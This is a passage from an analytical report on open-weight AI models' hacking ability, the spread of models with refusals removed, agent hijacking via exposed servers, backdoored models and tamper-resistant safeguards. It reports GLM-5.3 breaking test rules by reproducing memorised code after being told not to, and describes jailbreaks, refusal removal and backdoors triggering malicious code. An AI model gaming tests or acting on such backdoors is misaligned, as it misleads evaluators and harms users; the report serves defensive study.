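| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

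On PortBench, the closed model Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as the open-weight GLM-5.2. GPQA's science questions no longer separate the models, because they all score close to the maximum, so those results alone would suggest that open models had caught up. PortBench is private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

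Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one fixed set of benchmarks can't track the gap between open-weight and closed models over several years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

CAISI tries to avoid the problem by putting all the tests on one scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points better would have odds of 10 to 4 and solve it about 71% of the time. The method can compare models that were given different tests, but the position of a model given only one test is much less certain.

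### Kimi K3

That happened to Kimi K3 a month later. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on it because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. This benchmark gives an agent 41 versions of V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Each version contains a real flaw, and the agent sees the patch that fixed it. The agent must build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for milestones that range from triggering the faulty code to running any program it chooses on the victim's machine.

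Kimi K3 achieved 32% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 achieved 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, which the most capable closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An agent with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an agent with a 30% rate has a 15% chance of succeeding at most once. The two most reliable closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's comparison succeeded six and seven times.

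The lag looks shorter when measured from the first success instead of the average. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, after Mythos Preview. Both models came out in April 2026. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. Kimi K3 therefore came close to that result three months later.

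Every model would probably do worse on a network with active defenders, which the range lacks, but the effect on open models' lag behind closed ones is less clear. An agent that makes more clumsy attempts would trigger more alarms, so open models might fall further behind on monitored networks. Clumsy attempts would hurt them much less when they search for flaws in a private copy of the software.

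The security company Irregular found the same uneven progress when it tested its own copy of Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the opening stages but never a whole scenario. At the end of 2025, every model with published results had scored zero, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026. On Irregular's hardest tests, which require finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

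### GLM-5.3 and the end-of-year models

AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On one test, an open model repeated that jump within about four months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because of the model's hacking skills, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

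Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with ten attempts at each flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to show which model is better. On an internal Anthropic test of taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6% and Kimi K3 on none.

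Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter rules, so it has some interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But the result also made a rival's cheap model look nearly as good as Anthropic's own. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

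Open-weight models that matched Mythos Preview in August still trailed the best closed models available that month. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 also depends heavily on the baseline. The release added little to what AI could do compared with Mythos Preview, but it was a large step up from the open models already available, because Kimi K3 had not produced any complete attacks on the same 41 flaws. The comparison with open models matters more for an attacker without access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

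Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Two months of this training took Z.ai's model from well behind Mythos Preview to nearly level with it on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2's June score therefore understated what a skilled and well-equipped team could get from the same base model. By contrast, OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking had barely improved its performance.

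The estimates below use different tests and should not be averaged.

| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
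| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, so by its measures open models are further behind at hacking than at other work.

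### Whether the gap is closing

AISI's figures suggest that open models got closer to closed ones between 2025 and mid-2026, but Raschka's longer record of general ability shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

Mozilla's report on open-source AI makes the strongest case that open models are catching up with closed ones. It used data from METR, which rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in the time a human expert needs. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and open models were about 4.4 months behind. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every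 5.5 months for closed ones.

If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Their 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and they would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). This forecast is fragile because it extends two curves fitted to a limited number of models, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, itself notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. Since Mozilla's data ended on 1 September, Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

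The lag could depend on when closed models are released if open-weight developers train on those models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Keeping a closed model private would then lengthen the lag. In September, three American security agencies accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, an allegation Mozilla describes as "asserted, and unshown". GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had restricted access to that model, which is some evidence that open-weight developers don't depend strongly on distillation.

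### Errors in each direction

The measured lag overstates how far behind determined attackers using open models would be, because the testers spent little effort on getting the best out of those models. AISI made no special adjustments for them and thinks its results are slightly too low. An attacker could spend weeks on better instructions and scaffolds, which greatly improved performance in the cheap experiments by Wei and colleagues.

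Other errors make open models look better than they are. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a separate set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. Memorisation could also raise scores on ExploitBench, since its flaws and their patches are public. A newer open model may have been trained on more material about them than an older closed model was, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

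The biggest difference between the tests and real use is in the safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. A criminal with a normal account can use an open model's full ability, but only what a closed model will still do with its filters on. For that person, the gap is smaller than the published four to seven months, and the open model may sometimes be more useful. For a vetted defender with fewer restrictions, the published lag is about right.

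The open models' own refusals made little difference in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking questions, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.3 refused more firmly in conversation, but *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

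Refusals may matter more for biological weapons, where a model can do harm just by answering a question. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. It answered far more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers, not how much an attacker would learn. AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other abilities, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

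### What it costs to run an open agent

Open models are much cheaper than closed ones at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

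An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help little if the agent gets stuck at the same step every time. Skilled work can be cheap too. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

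These prices are for hosted services, where a provider can see what its customers do. Running a large model privately is much harder. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI processors, and vLLM's developers, who make a popular program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed for an H100, 64 processors would cost $160 to $192 an hour.

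Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size had trailed the closed leader by only three points. A lone attacker with one machine therefore faces a considerably longer lag than the headline figures show.

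This protection is weaker against organised groups, which can rent processors or share the cost of a large installation that can serve many users at once. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would sell access to open models through their own hidden services, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. A buyer would then need neither the hardware nor the skill to run the model.

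### How much of the time defenders can use

Project Glasswing is the clearest example of defenders using the lag. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out about four months later. After a weakness is found, someone has to write a fix and every affected user has to install it. If an open model arrives five months after a closed one, a defender who waits one month for access, spends one month searching and needs two months to install the fixes has only one month left for delays.

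Organisations outside such a programme have less time or none. Saxe argues that restricting Mythos kept it from many defenders while open models gave attackers strong tools. Hugging Face's staff had a milder version of this problem in July, when closed models refused to analyse the attack on their company.

Supporters and critics of open release also disagree about whether attackers or defenders move faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point holds best for widely used software, where one fix can protect everybody who installs updates automatically. A hospital with old equipment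 and few technical staff may stay exposed long after a fix exists, so a seven-month lag may be hardly better for it than a four-month one.

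## How modified models spread and what misuse has been observed

Removing a model's refusals is now easy, and once one person has done it, thousands of others can use the result. In August 2026, University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a free program that automates the removal and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says this used to be a job for a senior data scientist.

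### From one altered copy to many users

To make an altered model, someone usually downloads the official version, removes its refusals on their own machine, and uploads the result to a sharing site under a new name. Other people compress it to fit smaller computers and upload those versions too. Users can then run any of these on their own hardware with a program such as Ollama, and only the person who made the original change needs to know how it worked.

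| Stage | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Altering a downloaded copy | Only the person doing it |
| Publishing it on a sharing site | The site and its visitors, who see the description and the download count |
| Copying or compressing it | The site, if the new version goes back there |
| Running it on a private machine | Only the user |
| Running it through a hosting service | The service, if it keeps records |
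| Running it on a server left open to the internet | Anyone can find the server, but usually only its owner could see what people ask it to do |

Outsiders can count the modified models that people publish, but they can't track how those models are used. Download counts don't reliably show how many people use a model, because one person can download it many times and hundreds of people can share one copy.

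Hosting services could in principle see more. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The company says its customers need such models to test their defences. It offers a moderation layer but has not yet set up robust identity checks. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises "zero retention by default". Unlike the hidden criminal services that Saxe predicted, this company operates openly and for a stated defensive purpose. But if it keeps no records, it could give investigators little after an attack.

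### Altered models on Hugging Face

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November. In May, WXXI News had counted over 6,000 models under the single label "abliterated", about ten times as many as the roughly 600 in 2024. The July count covered several labels, so it can't be compared with the May count to measure growth.

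The 6,500 models labeled as altered make up about 0.3% of the more than 2 million public models on the site. This count leaves out altered models without the label, and it can include several compressed versions of the same model. The label also doesn't prove that the alteration worked or that the model kept its abilities.

Hugging Face's rules give it grounds to act against at least some of these models. They forbid content that attempts to generate malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* adds that uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they publish, particularly for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and that the company can remove content and suspend accounts.

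The rules are less clear about general-purpose models that no longer refuse requests. Such a model can write malware, but it can also write fiction or help a security team rehearse an attack, and its uploader may not have designed it for any of these uses. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. This may be because the company judges models mainly by how their uploaders present them. If so, an uploader could keep nearly the same file online by changing its description. The rules also allow case-by-case decisions, but ConductAtlas notes that they don't define the criteria.

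Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. When the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free program for removing refusals, told WXXI News that he was working to keep it available if platforms took down altered models. He sees AI models as tools, like search engines, and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

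### Model servers open to the internet

Some people who run open models at home or at work also let strangers use them, usually by mistake. Ollama, a program for running these models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't ask for a password unless the owner adds one. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days.

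The figure of 175,000 exposed servers is a running total. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed servers. The number an attacker could reach on a given day is probably much closer to these smaller figures than to 175,000.

Most of the servers ran small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all much less capable than the models that did well in the government hacking tests. The models on these servers could write large numbers of fraudulent emails at someone else's expense but would probably struggle to carry out a long attack on a network.

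About 48% of the servers listed models that could call tools. SentinelOne considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger could get a connected agent to read private files or run commands. But the listing doesn't show which tools the owner has connected, if any. At least 201 servers, or about 0.1%, used a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be much higher, since the researchers could read only some of the instructions.

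The scan found opportunities for misuse but recorded no crimes. Yet OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of these models for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. An incident count based on such entries would count exposed servers as attacks.

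### Attack agents on other people's models

Decoy servers provide better evidence of misuse because they record what visitors try to do. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Michael Clark (2026) describes how a stranger began using an exposed Ollama server on 12 June 2026 to run an automated hacking tool. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig could read every instruction the tool sent. Over two days, the tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the server couldn't provide. The other four were open, including a version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed.

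The request for that version suggests some demand for altered models among people who build attack tools. But the builder had evidently designed the tool to work with both open and closed models, so using the exposed server mainly saved money. Every target was a practice system on a private network, and Sysdig could not tell whether the tool was for crime or legitimate testing, though using the server without permission was theft in either case.

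Between March and May, Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* recorded three more operators using its decoys to power offensive tools. Two ran autonomous programs for testing network security. The third ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions meant to suppress refusals.

Symantec caught a more aggressive agent that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and came with about 74 tools. The agent was meant to look for exposed models, use them to plan break-ins, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The operators sent the full instructions to Symantec's decoy, apparently believing it was a real model.

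The decoy ran none of the tools, so the capture is good evidence of the operators' aims but not of what they achieved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers there were or how many victims they compromised. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, most of the more than 127,000 requests the decoy received came from strangers looking for models, trying stolen keys or checking for exposed settings, so the total is not a count of attacks by this agent.

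The Symantec case is also limited evidence about open weights specifically. The agent looked for companies' paid accounts and stolen keys as well as private servers, and part of its instructions were meant to persuade commercial models to cooperate. Thieves also target closed models in other ways. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes an intruder who took over a company's cloud account in May 2026 and sent nearly 200,000 requests to its AI models in two minutes before the service limited the traffic. An exposed private server usually has no provider to notice such a surge, so a similar theft could continue until the owner looked into it.

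### Requests for help with terrorism

Most of the 27 models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark were unmodified. Across all 27, about a third of responses gave real assistance. In 15% of responses, the model warned about the danger and then answered in full. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests with the same technical content gave research as their purpose instead of an intention to cause harm.

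Unaltered models can already be useful to a patient misuser, and how much an altered copy adds depends on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations. Removing refusals would therefore make much more difference for requests about explosives than for the others.

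Openness did not predict how well a model refused. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open one from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The pilot included only four closed models, so it provides little evidence about closed models in general.

The graders compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this. One answer is a low threshold, since each model gave about 90 responses on average, but a single accurate answer may be all a misuser needs. The pilot did not test whether anyone could act on the answers.

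### When the user is the victim

Attackers can use an altered model to target the people who download it. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, trained an open-weight model to write code with a serious security flaw. Digital Trends reports that the training took ten poisoned examples and about an hour, and cost less than $100. An attacker could use the flaw to run commands on any machine that had the code installed.

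Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to corrupt than smaller ones. Anthropic had tested a cruder backdoor in 2025 on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that size made almost no difference. The experiments were quite different, but neither suggests that choosing a larger model protects the user.

A backdoor can also stay hidden during ordinary testing. For AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used a single LoRA adapter to train a backdoor into five open-weight models. The models added malicious code every time someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, but otherwise behaved normally. A company that tested such a model on its own website code would have missed the backdoor.

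The corruption can also come from training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. This is a particular concern for developers who train on public trajectories, as the *Rufus-Air* team did with 17 datasets. The attacker may not need to publish a dataset. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted malicious text where a teacher model would encounter it, and the student model learned to leak data.

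People who use strangers' servers face a similar danger. Someone advertised one researcher's decoy server as a source of "free" models, and a real coding agent connected to it. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, the decoy received the agent's history, its tool results and a list of the tools on the user's machine. A malicious operator could have copied these or sent back harmful commands.

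Researchers created all the poisoned models described here, so these cases show that such attacks take few resources, but not how common they are. Users of models that don't refuse requests may be especially exposed because they often download from anonymous uploaders. They also expect the model to do whatever it is told, so they might not see harmful output in a test as a sign of poisoning.

### Repairing a corrupted agent

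A user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what triggers it, so they can't train the agent to ignore the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for such models. Huang and colleagues tested a repair that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the agent and then trains it away, hoping the unknown one disappears too.

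Researchers trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B that made it carry out a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money, when it encountered a trigger, such as a particular city or language. The backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it.

| Original backdoors | What the defender did | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Added a known backdoor | About 56% |
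| One | Added it, then trained it away | 35 of 40 |
| Two to four | Added a known backdoor | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| Two to four | Added it, then trained it away | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four | Found one of the originals and trained it away | 52 of 60 of the others |

After the first step alone, some of the original triggers set off the new backdoor's action instead of their own. The agent still recognised these triggers but had learned a different response to them. The second step fixed most of these cases. It worked better when the training examples had the agent do the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they had it announce the trigger and decline to act on it (14 of 18).

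The repair is promising but not good enough to make an untrusted model safe. In 5 of the 40 runs, the original backdoor still worked more than 5% of the time, which is a considerable risk for an agent that can move money. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired agent more closely and found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity, although it behaved normally. They did not design their backdoors to survive further training, though a determined attacker might, and they tested only one small model in one test environment.

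The repair involves further training on ordinary agent tasks. Such training can weaken refusal, so a developer who used the repair would need to repeat the safety tests. Starting again from the original developer's weights is simpler for users who can do so, provided the weights are clean and the users don't need anything the altered version added.

### Misuse that nobody records

Most reports of people misusing altered models are anecdotes. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and that a member of a crime forum advised someone planning scam calls to use a program that removes a model's refusals. Neither account shows that an attack followed. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. That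 total covers at least 11 tools and does not separate open models from closed ones.

Published incidents are likely to include more misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if both are misused equally often. A closed model's provider may notice misuse and report it, while misuse of an open model on a private machine may be discovered only if the police seize the computer.

Victims often can't identify the model an attacker used. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used an unrestricted open model or jailbroken a closed one, according to a statement quoted by Willison. If OpenAI had not come forward, either side of the debate over open models could have cited the case as evidence.

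A small calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Let d be the chance that an incident comes to light and that someone traces it to an open model. If there were N independent incidents, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

P(no known cases) = (1 − d)^N

If each incident has a 1% chance of becoming known (d = 1%), the chance of hearing of no cases is 90% if there were 10 incidents and 37% if there were 100. Hearing of none would then favour the lower number by only about 2.5 to 1. With d = 20%, the chances are 11% and practically zero, so hearing of none would nearly rule out 100 incidents.

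The chance that misuse becomes known depends on the kind of misuse. It is probably very low when someone asks a private model for advice and never acts on it. It should be higher for a large break-in because the victim notices the damage, although investigators can still fail to trace it to a particular model. A lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against many large attacks than against widespread small-scale help. But it is not evidence of hidden misuse either. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face are evidence of supply and interest, and some of that interest comes from security researchers and the police, who may use such models to simulate attacks.

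### Data that would settle the question

Seized computers would be the most direct source of evidence on misuse. Investigators could record whether a suspect had a local model, whether someone had altered it, what the suspect asked and whether the answers contributed to the crime. They would need to do this for a whole class of cases, such as every ransomware arrest in a year, because looking only at cases already linked to AI would exaggerate AI's role. The sample would still leave out criminals the police never catch.

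Researchers could use decoy servers to measure which models attackers prefer. The servers would offer a model in its ordinary form and with its refusals removed, along with what looks like access to a closed model, and researchers would record which one each operator chose. They would have to count operators instead of requests, since one scanner can send thousands. If attackers mostly chose the version without refusals, that would indicate that removing refusals matters to them, but if they took whatever was free, price would matter more.

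Researchers could also compare attacks before and after the release of a capable open model such as GLM-5.3, since it becomes available to everyone on a known day. If attacks that the model can carry out increased and other attacks did not, that would suggest the release had contributed. New closed models and better detection could produce a similar pattern, so one release would not be enough evidence, but the same result after several releases would be hard to explain in other ways.

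## Whether safeguards in the weights can survive modification

According to a review by Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights, so a developer can only hope to make removal harder. Tamper resistance therefore means how much data, computing and skill an attacker needs to make the model do what its developer tried to prevent.

Safeguards have to be hard enough to remove that they deter even the most capable attacker, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else. Trained refusals fall far short of this, since free software can now remove them in minutes. Researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, to scramble it afterwards, or to train the model to withstand simulated attacks.

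### Filtering text before pretraining

Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, instead of just uncovering knowledge already in its weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes text about biology that could help someone make a weapon from a model's training data. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on such topics, and a simple program searched the training documents for them. Fewer than one document in ten contained two or more terms. The strong version of the filter removed all of these. The weak version did the same for most of the training text, but for the final stage of training it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put many harmless ones back. The most thorough use of the classifier added only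 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to biological weapons. The exam needed cleaning up first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer separately, the strong filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would achieve. The average on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

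A document about something else may still contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model never learned to predict. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30. These figures measure how little medicine the models had learned, not how hard it would be to teach them later.

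### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with a finished model and tries to remove part of what it knows. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to reduce, in simplified form,

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h(x) is the model's internal activity when it reads text x, and h₀ is the original model's activity. The text x_f covers the unwanted subject and x_r is other text. The first term pushes activity on the unwanted subject towards a random direction u of strength c, so that the model processes the subject as noise. The second term keeps its activity on everything else as it was, and α sets the balance.

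Circuit breaking works in a similar way, but pushes the model's internal activity at right angles to its original direction. Latent adversarial training disturbs this activity to draw out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to resist it.

Unlearning methods such as RMU seem to block access to knowledge more than they erase it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned an RMU-treated model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once, whereas models trained on filtered data improved gradually.

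### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-Resistant Safeguards, or TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, prepares the model for the attack itself. In the inner step, the training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would. In the outer step, it measures how much harmful ability the copy has gained and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Simplified, the outer step reduces

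L(θ) = L_harm(A(θ)) + λ · L_keep(θ)

where θ stands for the original weights and A(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. L_harm is high if the attacked copy has become good at the harmful subject, L_keep is high if the original has lost useful abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. The program repeats this with many attacks. Ideally, the weights end up at a point from which fine-tuning makes little progress.

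Simulating an attack for every update takes a lot of compute, and a real attacker can try something the simulation left out. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind each train against only a narrow class of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

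### How long the defences last

Filtering has held up best. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two passes through the papers behind the WMDP-Bio exam, about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This result is encouraging for a company that wants to train a filtered model on its own bug fixes, though Wikipedia articles are very different from agent trajectories.

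Defences added after pretraining perform much better in their inventors' papers than in other people's tests. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The defences that withstood repeated fine-tuning usually left the model with much less general knowledge and fluency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite work that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

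Steps and examples are different units. Each step of the attack on the filtered models used 16 stretches of text, so 10,000 steps used about 160,000. A defence that lasted "thousands of examples" may therefore have lasted only a few hundred steps.

Even 10,000 fine-tuning steps are not very expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to create, and the dangerous material itself would require more expertise.

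One of their experiments gives this idea some support. They attacked the weakly filtered model with 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most dangerous, and the model learned less than it did from the same amount of text in the selected papers. This suggests that an attacker can't expect the best result from just any text on the subject. But nobody has measured how much effort it would take to assemble a useful collection of dangerous material, and the first person to do so could share it as easily as a modified model.

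### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

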